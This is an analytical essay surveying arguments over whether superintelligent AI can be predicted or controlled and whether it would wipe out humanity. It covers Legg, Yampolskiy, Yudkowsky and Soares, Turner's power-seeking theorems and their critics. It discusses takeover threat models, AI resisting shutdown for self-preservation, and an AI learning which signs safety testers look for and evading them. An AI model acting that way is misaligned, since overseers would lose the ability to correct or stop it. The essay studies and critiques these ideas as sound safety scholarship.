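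That doesn't follow from the proof, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Hunt and Yampolskiy compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette with "a live round in almost every chamber". If nobody could know anything about how superintelligence would affect human survival, nobody could know that almost every chamber was loaded. One could still argue that the risk is unacceptable because nobody can rule out disaster, and Hunt and Yampolskiy say something like this when they put the burden of proof on the companies. This argument supports caution, but it gives no reason to expect disaster.

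### A sequence that defeats its predictor

Shane Legg asked whether a simple program could learn to predict everything that isn't too complicated. His paper, *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), answers this for sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next bit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg assumes it has unlimited computing time, memory and data.

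For any predictor p, he builds a sequence by always choosing the opposite of its guess:

x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on

The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong, by the same argument that ruled out a halting test. Random guessing doesn't help much, because each bit can be set to whichever value the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor then has at most a 50% chance of getting each bit right.

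The sequence isn't complicated, either. Legg measures complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence. A program can produce the contrary sequence by running p and flipping its answers, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c, where c is a small constant.

Now suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. If p were much simpler than n, its contrary sequence would also have complexity below n. Then p ought to be able to learn that sequence, but it gets every bit wrong. Therefore

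K(p) > n − c

and a predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity has to be about that complex itself. Legg showed that such predictors exist. He also showed that beyond some level, probably around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of mathematical system, nobody can prove within the system that any particular program is one of them.

Legg did not prove that simple minds can't predict complex ones. Take the predictor that starts by guessing 0 and then guesses that each bit will be the same as the last. The sequence built to contradict its every guess is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which another simple predictor could get right by alternating between 1 and 0. Some simple predictors can also learn sequences far more complex than themselves. For instance, a predictor that always guesses 0 will eventually succeed on any sequence that ends in 0s forever, however many random bits come first.

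Unlike the contrary sequence, a yearly record of humanity's survival is easy to learn by Legg's standard. If each year is marked 1 when humanity exists and 0 when it doesn't, and humanity never returns after extinction, the record is either 1s forever or a run of 1s followed by 0s forever. A predictor that always answers "same as last year" makes at most one mistake on any such sequence. It is still useless to us, because that one mistake is failing to predict extinction. Legg's theorem is about whether a predictor is eventually right, so it doesn't address whether people can get AI right the first time, which is what they want to know.

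We could instead treat all of an AI's behaviour as the sequence. Legg also proved that one short, fixed predictor eventually learns every sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. An AI has to act in real time, so if its behaviour and its surroundings are computable at all, they almost certainly meet this condition. The predictor is no practical help, because guessing the bit after the hundredth may require running about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or roughly 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in all, and nobody can tell when it will stop making mistakes. But the result does mean that no practical machine could produce Legg's truly unlearnable sequences.

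An AI that knew what people had predicted could deliberately do the opposite, like the contrary sequence in Legg's construction. For example, an AI that wanted to pass a safety test might learn which signs the testers look for and avoid showing them. This seems to me the realistic danger in Legg's construction, since a predictor is much weaker when the system it predicts can study it. Still, the AI would need a reason to defeat the forecast. A chess master who knows which opening a novice expects may choose another, but he won't lose the game just because she has predicted that he will win.

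### Does alignment presuppose prediction?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that anyone who solves the alignment problem must first have solved what they call the prediction problem, because knowing that a system is aligned requires knowing what kinds of outcome it will work towards. Many researchers hope instead that if people can give a superintelligence the right goals, they may not need to predict what it will do.

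Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that someone who knows a system's goal needn't foresee each move, but they ask how anyone could know an AI's goal. They consider three views of what an AI's goals, or utility function, might be. On the first, a goal is just a summary of behaviour, so rabbits want carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. We would then have to know what the AI tends to do before we could know its goals. On the second, the AI learns its goals in training, and they may not be the ones its trainers intended. The essay gives the example of a robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth. When it gets some red paint, it starts painting the floor, because it had learned to seek red floors. On the third, engineers write the goals directly into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this would solve the problem, but they consider it a fantasy given how people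 build AI today.

I find this convincing as a limit on knowing that a system is aligned, but it doesn't prevent a system from being aligned. People might train a superintelligence that wants them to flourish without being able to show that they had done so. Humanity could then be fine even if the prediction problem is insoluble, though it would be reckless to count on this.

The argument about learned goals also leaves open a way to predict behaviour. If researchers could look inside the robot and find that it represents red floors as good, they could predict the painting before it started. This wouldn't require them to have predicted the behaviour already.

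Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and offer a reason to think the problem is insoluble. They argue that no intelligent system can be certain of the outcome of its own deliberation before it has deliberated. A safety test would have to be simpler than the system it judges, so the system could run the test on itself and learn the outcome in advance. Their first claim rules this out, so no such test can exist.

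The argument is weak because a safety test needs to predict very little. Someone deciding between pasta and ratatouille may not know which she will choose, but she knows she won't poison her guests, and she can predict that without weighing the two dishes. The paper's standard is certainty, and perhaps she can't be certain even about the poison. If so, the paper shows only that nobody can be certain about a superintelligence. That is a much weaker conclusion than the one in its summary, which says that the results of a superintelligence's arrival may be impossible to predict.

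### The perpetual safety machine

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) also moved from prediction to control. He concluded that humanity couldn't remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He argued that people could make AI safer but never completely safe, and that partial safety wasn't enough when everyone's life was at stake. He allowed that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, and described the control of deterministic systems as solvable in theory. But the halting problem is undecidable for deterministic machines, so determinism alone can't make a system controllable. A noughts and crosses program is easy to control because the game has so few positions that someone can check them all.

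His position in 2026 is similar but blunter. At the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul, according to Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026), he said that real control requires people to predict a system's specific actions as well as its general behaviour, and that they can't. On The Great Simplification he gave the example of a flight-booking tool, whose makers can list what might go wrong, such as a departure after the traveller's required arrival date, and test for it. Nobody can write such a list for a system that discovers new physics. He wants governments to ban general superintelligence permanently and developers to build narrow tools instead, such as those for protein folding.

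The physics example is good and doesn't depend on his proof. If testers can't imagine what a system might do, they will leave the worst cases out of their tests. But a forecast of the outcome may be enough to control the system, even without predicting every specific action.

His main argument now is an analogy with perpetual motion. He told the podcast that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine", one that never makes a mistake, however much it improves itself and whoever attacks it, and he considers such a machine just as impossible. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sets out the reasoning of an earlier interview premise by premise, lists the supporting claims: no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely, a self-modifying system can store parts of its code outside itself, and an existential disaster leaves no second chance.

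Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate the conservation of energy. No comparable law rules out flawless software. The evidence against it is a long record of bugs, most of which kill nobody. The analogy with perpetual motion is stronger when it concerns how long safety must last, because any fixed annual risk above zero makes a fatal mistake almost certain over a long enough period. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, humanity's chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving 500 years is below 1 per cent.

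But the annual risk needn't stay the same. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total risk over all future years is less than 2 per cent. So a machine can be imperfect in every year of its existence and still probably never destroy anyone. Yampolskiy has to argue that the risk won't fall quickly enough to keep the total low, and the existence of bugs doesn't show that. The risk might rise as AIs become more capable, or fall because they become better at finding mistakes and want to fix them.

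In the same interview, the host asked about his widely reported estimate that AI has a more than 99 per cent chance of causing human extinction. He said the figure just represents the impossibility of building a superintelligence that people control, and that once one exists, it is a question of time before it decides to do something with us. "Something" could include leaving people alone. To get from losing control to extinction, he needs a claim about what such a system would want. He makes one in his 2019 paper, where he writes that final goals can be completely arbitrary, but all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. That is a prediction about minds far smarter than ours, and if it is correct, people can know something important about those minds despite his proof.

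## The case that the end is foreseeable though the moves are not

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), base a whole forecast on a claim like Yampolskiy's about instrumental goals. They present the forecast in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) and its long online supplement.

The "It" of the title is a superintelligence that people build with anything like current methods. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives human extinction as "the expected outcome" of doing that. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity might be able to build one safely with a lot more time, so their claim doesn't cover every superintelligence there could ever be. Their argument runs roughly like this:

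1. A strong chess program's moves are unpredictable to a weaker player, but its win is not.
2. In the same way, a superintelligence will reach whatever goals it has, by means that nobody can foresee.
3. People currently have very little ability to choose those goals, and most of the goals it might have leave no place for humans.
4. So if anyone builds one, humanity is lost.

Nobody knows which goals a superintelligence would have, but Yudkowsky and Soares think they can predict the result anyway. Their third step amounts to the claim that nearly every possible goal leads to the same result. Similarly, a marble released at the rim of a funnel comes out at the same place whichever way it rolls.

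### Surer of the end than of any move

Vingean uncertainty, which is uncertainty about exactly what a more intelligent agent will do, increases with the gap in skill, according to the Arbital web page *Vinge's Principle*. It sounds paradoxical that a novice could predict the result of a game Stockfish plays without being able to predict its moves, because the moves determine the result.

Part of the answer is arithmetic. If she guesses each of Stockfish's moves correctly one time in three, her chance of guessing forty in a row is (1/3)⁴⁰, or about one in 12 billion billion. But her forecast that Stockfish will win would come true in any of an enormous number of different games.

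The many ways Stockfish could win don't fully explain why a novice can predict that it will beat her, because there are also an enormous number of ways it could lose. A second opponent could pick its moves at random, using the novice's own forecasts of Stockfish's moves as the odds. If she gives a certain knight move a 20 per cent chance, this opponent plays it 20 per cent of the time. She has the same expectations about each opponent's next move, yet she expects to lose to Stockfish and has a decent chance against the random player. She attributes a strange move by the random player to chance and looks for a way to exploit it, but a strange move by Stockfish makes her suspect that she has missed something.

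She treats the two differently because she believes that Stockfish chooses moves that tend to win. Her move forecasts don't include that belief, and she can't derive it from them because she can't follow all the lines of play they lead to. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It explains the difference by what players don't know. The rules fix every possible game, but neither people nor Stockfish can work out everything that follows from them. A surprising move by a stronger player is therefore evidence about the position, and usually bad news for the opponent.

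The game must also be complicated for the more capable player's win to be foreseeable. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a superintelligence could then do no better than draw against them.

### Which goal?

The novice's forecast fails if somebody has secretly set the program to play the variant of chess in which the first player to lose all their pieces wins. The better the program is at that variant, the more reliably she will be wrong.

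The chess example supports only the conditional claim that if a superintelligence pursues a goal, it will probably achieve it. This is nearly true by the definition of capability, though physical law puts some goals out of reach and people or rival AIs may be able to block others.

The system also has to have goals. Gallow asks in *Instrumental Divergence* why a machine couldn't play chess, manage someone's finances and direct air traffic without wanting anything, like most technology today. He then grants, for the sake of argument, that it would have goals. That seems fair, because every major AI laboratory explicitly aims to build systems that form goals and carry out long-term plans, as Collier notes in *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book.

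Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Gallow gives the examples of a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips, to dance the Macarena, or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. There are odd exceptions, such as a self-modifying mind that strongly wants to be stupid and so doesn't stay intelligent for long. Yudkowsky pictures a huge map of possible minds, with all of humanity inside one tiny circle.

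If the thesis is right, a machine could understand human morality perfectly and not care about it. This undercuts the common reassurance that anything so clever would see that killing people is wrong and therefore wouldn't do it. But the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. A child of any intelligence could grow up speaking any language, but a child who grows up in Lisbon will almost certainly speak Portuguese. Gallow raises this worry too, because a system that people train for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the other things it could want.

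### Eight purple whales

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the missing probability with an example about whales in *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page of the supplement. Someone predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. An imaginative writer could fill a book with stories of how this came about, and another could fill a book with stories in which it didn't, but nobody should conclude from this that the truth is somewhere in the middle. The prediction is far too specific to come true unless the dominant forces in the world are trying to bring it about.

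They think the prediction that superintelligence will turn out well is of the same kind. Each hopeful story describes one narrow path out of all the ways the future could go. People are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, so an AI pursuing something else would have no reason to keep them. According to a passage of the book that Collier quotes, an AI with strange purposes wouldn't happen to produce a world full of flourishing people, just as people don't happen to build houses with a prime number of stones.

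Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the stories, and counting stories is a bad way to forecast. But their conclusion depends on the exception, "unless the dominant forces are trying". A working hospital is also a tiny target among the possible arrangements of brick, steel and people, yet there are plenty of hospitals because people build them on purpose. AI developers are trying to make systems that treat people well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that current methods give developers very little control over where an AI steers. If they are right, nobody is aiming effectively at a narrow target; otherwise, its narrowness matters no more than it does for hospitals. The whale argument can't show whether they are right, because that depends on what training does.

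The range of acceptable AI goals also depends on the standard they must meet. Coexistence only requires that they leave humanity alive, and many imperfect sets of goals would do so. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), points out that an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is, strictly speaking, misaligned. Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs something far worse, such as an AI that gives human disempowerment much too little weight, or one that wants something so strongly that no harm to people could outweigh it.

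A goal can be almost right and still be lethal, though. Thorstad quotes an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible and it gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and it refused on moral grounds. He takes this as a sign that later systems won't read instructions so crudely. The refusal is decent evidence that the model can recognise what people would object to, but weaker evidence of what a system would do if it were running the trials. Yudkowsky and Soares also never said that a superintelligence would fail to understand us.

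### Means to almost any end

An AI whose goals have nothing to do with people, such as calculating the digits of π, might harm them without wanting to. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs with very different goals would seek many of the same things, and Bostrom refined the argument in 2012. Suppose an AI's goal is to calculate π. It has a reason to survive and to stop anyone changing its goal, because either its destruction or a new goal would end the calculation. It also has a reason to seek greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, which would let it calculate further. The same reasoning applies to making paperclips or almost any other goal. An AI indifferent to humans could still have reason to harm them, because they might switch it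 off and because, as Yudkowsky put it, they are made of atoms it can use for something else.

Thorstad breaks this reasoning into three claims of increasing strength:

- Power and resources would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power and resources.
- They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

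The argument for extinction depends on the last claim, but most of the reasoning about π supports only the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, being a billionaire would help Gallow get what he wants, but he isn't going to try to become one because it would take too much of his time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to conquer the world first, because that would delay the delivery.

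Some people reply to Gallow that these costs shrink as intelligence grows. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low for a superintelligence assumes something about its desires. His reply seems only partly right, because wasted effort and the risk of failure are costs to nearly any agent, and a more capable agent faces less of both. But Thorstad's objection to robbing a bank was not that he might get caught, so greater capability wouldn't make robbery any more attractive to him.

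The milk example also shows that convergence applies more strongly to some goals than to others. An AI calculating digits of π will always eventually benefit from extra resources, because there are always more digits to calculate, while an AI fetching milk has nothing more to gain once the milk has arrived. The gaps between the three claims become small if training produces at least one strong, open-ended goal and nothing that restrains it, but otherwise they stay wide.

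### A fork with four ends

Alexander Turner and several co-authors tried to put a theorem in place of these intuitions. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider an ideal agent that always takes the course of action that earns it the most reward, in a world with a finite number of states. (The final version appeared at a conference in 2021.) A small example contains the main idea:

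```
start --- left ---> OFF
      \-- right --> room ---> A, B or C
```

If the agent goes left, it ends in OFF, where somebody has switched it off. If it goes right, it enters a room where it can choose A, B or C. It stays forever in whichever of the four ends it reaches. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so only the end it reaches matters.

Now suppose we don't know how much reward each end gives, so we draw all four amounts independently from the same distribution. Each end is equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes left to OFF in one case out of four and right in the other three. With n ends on the right, it goes right with probability n/(n + 1), so with 99 ends it would accept being switched off in one case out of a hundred.

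Turner and colleagues don't need random draws, because they take any list of rewards and consider every way of shuffling it among the states. The rewards 9, 5, 2 and 0, for instance, can go to the four ends in 24 ways. The agent goes left in the six where OFF gets the 9, and right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any list, the shuffles that favour settling in one particular resting state never outnumber those that favour settling somewhere else.

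Power here means the ability to achieve a range of goals. It is measured by the average reward an agent could get, across many possible goals, if it acted as well as possible. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, OFF gives an average of 1/2. From the room, the agent can take the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4, so going right seeks power in this sense.

Turner and colleagues also apply the result to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player around a maze. A player who dies is stuck on one final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other resting states. Avoiding immediate death is therefore best under most ways of assigning reward, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

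Turner and colleagues infer from results like these that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that agents that care a lot about the future would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else. They don't prove that this would come at others' expense, and they write in their discussion that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking disempowers other agents.

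We also can't infer much about what an agent will do from its wish to stay switched on. Thorstad points out that the theorem applies equally to an agent that wants to help humanity, since it can't help anybody once it is off. Such an agent would seek power, as Turner and colleagues define it, to be more useful. Their result concerns how an AI might respond to an attempt to shut it down. Anyone forecasting extinction must also explain why the AI would be doing something lethal in the first place.

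### Goals out of a hat

The three-in-four figure depends on letting the agent choose between A, B and C. If chance decides between them instead, the agent has to compare the reward for OFF with the average reward for the other three. If the rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, that average is as likely to be below the reward for OFF as above it. The chance of going right therefore drops from three quarters to one half, although the branch still has three ends.

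Gallow proves something more general. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires come at random from the space of all possible desires. In any one-off decision, she is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. With three or more acts, some can still be likelier choices than others, because she is somewhat biased towards acts that leave less to chance. In one of his illustrations the three acts have chances of 38, 33 and 29 per cent, which isn't far from a third each. He also finds a bias towards keeping her present desires and one towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such. (Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute even the case for keeping one's desires. They argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require it.)

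Seeking power often gives Sia more options later, which counts in its favour, but it also makes her future less predictable, which counts against it. Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is slightly more sympathetic to the claim that power is a convergent goal. He finds at least some truth in it, but warns that it may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

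Gallow's results are less comforting than they look, however. If Sia's desires are random and she is capable enough to bring about any world she likes, her favourite is equally likely to be any possible world, and very few of those contain people. The whale argument would then hold even without instrumental convergence. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on whether an AI's goals resemble a random draw.

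Thorstad thinks that counting the ways an agent's values could be shuffled among possible outcomes doesn't show how dangerous the agent is. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but if those two values were swapped, he would prefer the robbery. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of outcomes creates many more shuffles in which he does something terrible, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous, because his upbringing didn't form his values by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues had themselves noted that some shuffles may be likelier than others in practice and that AI designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they added that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage bad power-seeking.

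Thorstad also asks what happens if engineers replace OFF with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If there are ten such states, in each of which the agent counts different sheep, then by the same calculation it goes to Dreamland in ten cases out of thirteen. Either this is an easy way to make a dangerous AI harmless, or a sensible agent would notice that the ten states are nearly the same and value them nearly equally. If the latter, counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, both here and in the original fork.

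A weaker version of the theorem seems to survive this. Unlike the sheep, which are all alike, the futures open to an AI that stays switched on differ in many ways that a goal could depend on. Random goals would therefore tend to favour staying on, even if the exact fraction is meaningless. But this doesn't solve the more serious problem that trained goals aren't random.

Later papers tried to bring the theorem closer to trained systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that many agents that don't act optimally have similar tendencies, so long as they can be redirected towards different goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers which goals a trained agent could have. Training rules out any goal that would have made the agent behave differently during training.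 Many goals remain, and Krakovna and Kramar assume for simplicity that the agent ends up with one of them at random.

In the fork, this would apply to an agent that never came near any of the four ends in training. Its training rewards would fit any set of values for those ends, so the three-in-four calculation would apply again. This improves the argument, because people worry about how AI will behave in new situations. But it still assumes that the values are random. Someone who has learned not to steal from the shops in one town doesn't pick an attitude to theft at random on arriving in the next. Experiments are needed to find out whether AIs carry their training over in a similar way.

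### What the reviewers said

Several critics who take the danger from AI seriously still don't think the book justifies the claim in its title. One of them, Clara Collier, mainly objects that the book relies on a fast takeoff, a quick jump from AI that is worse than people at most intellectual tasks to AI that is far better, but gives the idea only two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets one try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier thinks this follows only if the jump is so abrupt that nobody can learn from the systems that come before it.

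Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, by an alignment researcher, defends him at length. The fictional takeover in the middle of the book deliberately uses AIs that can't improve themselves much until after humanity has lost. In an online discussion of *More Was Possible*, a reader adds that the AI in the story considers making itself smarter but decides against it for now because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem.

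*Contra Collier on IABIED* compares humanity's one try at handling a far more capable AI to deflecting an asteroid spotted too late for a second attempt. People may know a great deal about spacecraft, but if they miss, everyone dies. Likewise, an AI that attempts a takeover and fails can teach people something, but it doesn't give them experience with an AI that would have succeeded. This is a good answer to Collier's claim that gradual progress means more than one try, but it leaves open how likely the one try is to fail. A surgeon's first operation on a living patient is also a single try, and years of practice make it much more likely to go well.

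Collier also objects to how the book uses evidence. It argues that modern AIs will have strange goals because engineers grow them through training instead of writing them line by line. She points out that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected engineers to write them. The conclusion may be robust enough to hold in both cases, or Yudkowsky may not be letting the facts affect it. She suspects the latter, and notes that today's AIs learn from human writing, which could make their goals less alien.

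Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work will destroy the world, also looked for evidence for the claim in the title and were not satisfied. Kraus (2025) gave his verdict in the headline of his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Nobody can have direct evidence about superintelligences, but it is reasonable to ask for evidence that training gives people as little control over an AI's goals as the argument requires.

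The philosopher Will MacAskill challenged the book's confidence most strongly. *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, answered his short review of the book, and MacAskill then responded. The book's defenders say that current safety work is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that it will stay insufficient, even if people gain extra time and get help from AIs of roughly human ability. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover is between 1 and 40 per cent, which he considers high but not extremely high, and that many partial measures would each reduce it a little.

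Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, agreed that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* emphasises a much stronger claim than it justifies. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he called the book's first two parts the best explanation of the basic risk for general readers. But he expects the world to change in important ways before superintelligence arrives, and some of those changes could affect whether everyone dies.

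Bensinger answered that the two sides agree on much of what matters for decisions, and that someone who is 90 per cent confident that things will go well is still accepting a 10 per cent chance of ruin. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write in their supplement that even a fifty-fifty chance would be far more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. MacAskill replied that the book doesn't argue for a 10 per cent chance. A government might reasonably act the same way on either forecast, but if the risk is 10 per cent, humanity will probably survive, and the book predicts that it won't.

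## The case that coexistence can be expected

Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast assumes that an AI would gain something by removing people and have no reason to hold back. Those who expect coexistence dispute different parts of this. Some say the gain would be too small to motivate the AI. Others say the AI would lose a trading partner, or that it would lose less by making a deal than by fighting. Still others expect it to care about people, because it learned from them, because its makers built the concern in, or because intelligence makes minds kinder.

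### The price of sunlight

Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, often argue that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius R at a distance D. The disc has an area of πR², and by the time sunlight gets that far it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πD². Earth's share is therefore

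πR² / 4πD² = (R / 2D)²

Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. This share is R²/(4D²), where R is Earth's radius (about 6.37 million metres) and D is its distance from the Sun (about 150 billion metres). An AI could therefore surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), leave a gap for Earth, and lose less than a billionth of the Sun's energy.

The gap would have to follow Earth round its orbit. A fixed slot as wide as Earth, running all the way round the sphere, would take up R/D of it, or about 4 parts in 100,000. That is nearly 100,000 times as much as the moving gap, but still a tiny share of the sphere.

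In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky accepts that Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, but thinks this proves nothing about whether an AI would leave that light to us. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with about $170 billion. The same fraction of Arnault's wealth is about $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he would never miss it. If he spent $77 on a biscuit, his wanting it would explain the purchase far more than his wealth would.

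An AI that wanted to keep people alive would need only a tiny share of the solar system's energy to do it. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all human bodies together use about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth, though growing food would take much more.

The Arnault comparison is slightly unfair, since sunlight already reaches Earth and the AI would have to take it away. Arnault doesn't take $77 from strangers. But the law, his conscience, and the poor return on his time all deter him, and an AI in control of the Sun might have none of these constraints.

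The effective accelerationists could still be right if every superintelligence were content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky thinks the companies would prevent that, because if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also build a less lazy one to do its work. This is a good reason to expect at least one ambitious AI, but it doesn't show that the AI would succeed. If many AIs held each other in balance, as Wolfram expects, perhaps none could enclose the Sun.

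### Would an AI care a little?

The argument that sparing humanity would take only a small share of an AI's resources is much stronger if the AI has even a faint preference for leaving people alone. Soares and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued about this online, starting with a post by Soares about an AI with no such preference.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives several reasons why a wholly indifferent AI would kill humans. It could burn the biosphere for fuel and still collect the sunlight. People who had just built one superintelligence might also build another that could become a serious rival, and killing them might be easier than watching them forever. Horses became much rarer once people had cars, and many of the remaining ones survive because people like them.

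Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should quantify this. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He thought the main disadvantage of sparing people would be delay, because industrialising the planet at full speed would wreck the climate, and keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI by about a month. A very powerful AI would need almost no resources to guard against trouble from humans.

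If sparing humanity would take so little of an AI's resources, a tiny preference for or against doing so decides what happens. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano noted that people would happily spend more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Preferences seem to form in messy ways, and he saw no reason to be confident that an AI would have no preferences about the civilisation that made it.

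Soares conceded more than his post suggests, calling it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans. But he expected the AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he counts as killing us. He also did not confidently rule out a small human future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. His post was about an AI with no concern for people, and he thinks giving an AI even a little concern that lasts as it grows more capable is almost as hard as solving alignment.

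They resumed the argument under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano argued that humans are the only example we have of such capable minds, and that they do care slightly about what weaker creatures want. Yudkowsky had attributed this kindness to a list of accidents in human history, such as the need to trade favours and the habit of using empathy to understand others. Christiano thought the list supported his own view, because kindness looks less like a fluke if it has ten separate causes, and some other kind of mind could easily have a few causes of its own.

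Soares's better objection was that caring about a creature needn't mean leaving it as it is. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could turn them into wiser beings who understood friendship, a change the fish might not want. Christiano answered that most people who want to help someone will ask first, and will try something else if the person doesn't want to be murdered. Another participant in the discussion loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but still wouldn't mind a future without chickens.

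Christiano seems right that it is hard to justify confidence that an AI would be completely indifferent to people. But people have exterminated many species they didn't dislike, usually while pursuing other goals, and Christiano expects something similar to be the main danger from AI. He thinks humanity would be most likely to die in a conflict between powerful AIs, where one of them could gain a far larger share of everything by moving a couple of days faster. AIs too weak to take over safely might also kill a great many people in the attempt. He therefore put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50 per cent, even though he expects sparing people to take very little of an AI's resources.

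### Trading with something better at everything

An AI that didn't care about people at all might still keep them for what they produce. The usual argument for this relies on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, by which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Suppose an AI and a human can each spend an hour making either computer chips or meals:

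| | Chips per hour | Meals per hour | What one meal costs in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI is a hundred times better than the human at making meals and a thousand times better at making chips. The AI could make ten chips in the time it takes to make a meal, while the human could make only one chip in the time they need for a meal. If they trade five chips for each meal, the human cooks for an hour and gets five chips instead of one. The AI gives up five chips for a meal instead of ten. Both are better off, as they would be at any rate between one and ten chips per meal.

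The human earns little, however. An hour of human work produces one meal, and the AI will never trade more than ten chips for it, because it could make the meal itself in the time it takes to make ten chips. The AI makes a thousand chips in an hour, so an hour of human work is worth at most a hundredth of an hour of the AI's.

Whether the AI should keep the cook depends on what else it could do with the energy and land the cook uses. At 100 watts, a human body uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. If the AI runs on one kilowatt, that energy would run another copy of it for 2.4 hours, long enough to make 2,400 chips, while the cook's ten meals are worth at most 100 chips. The one-kilowatt figure is invented, but the AI would do better without the cook unless it needs more than 24 times that much power. Counting the land used to grow the cook's food would raise that threshold.

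Ricardo's calculation of comparative advantage compares trade with no trade, under the assumption that both parties survive and keep what they own. Yudkowsky objects that people can't assume this when one party is a superintelligence. Horses could presumably still have done useful work after the car arrived, but that work was worth less than their hay. He cites the European settlement of the Americas as a case where the land was worth more to the newcomers than trade with the people living on it.

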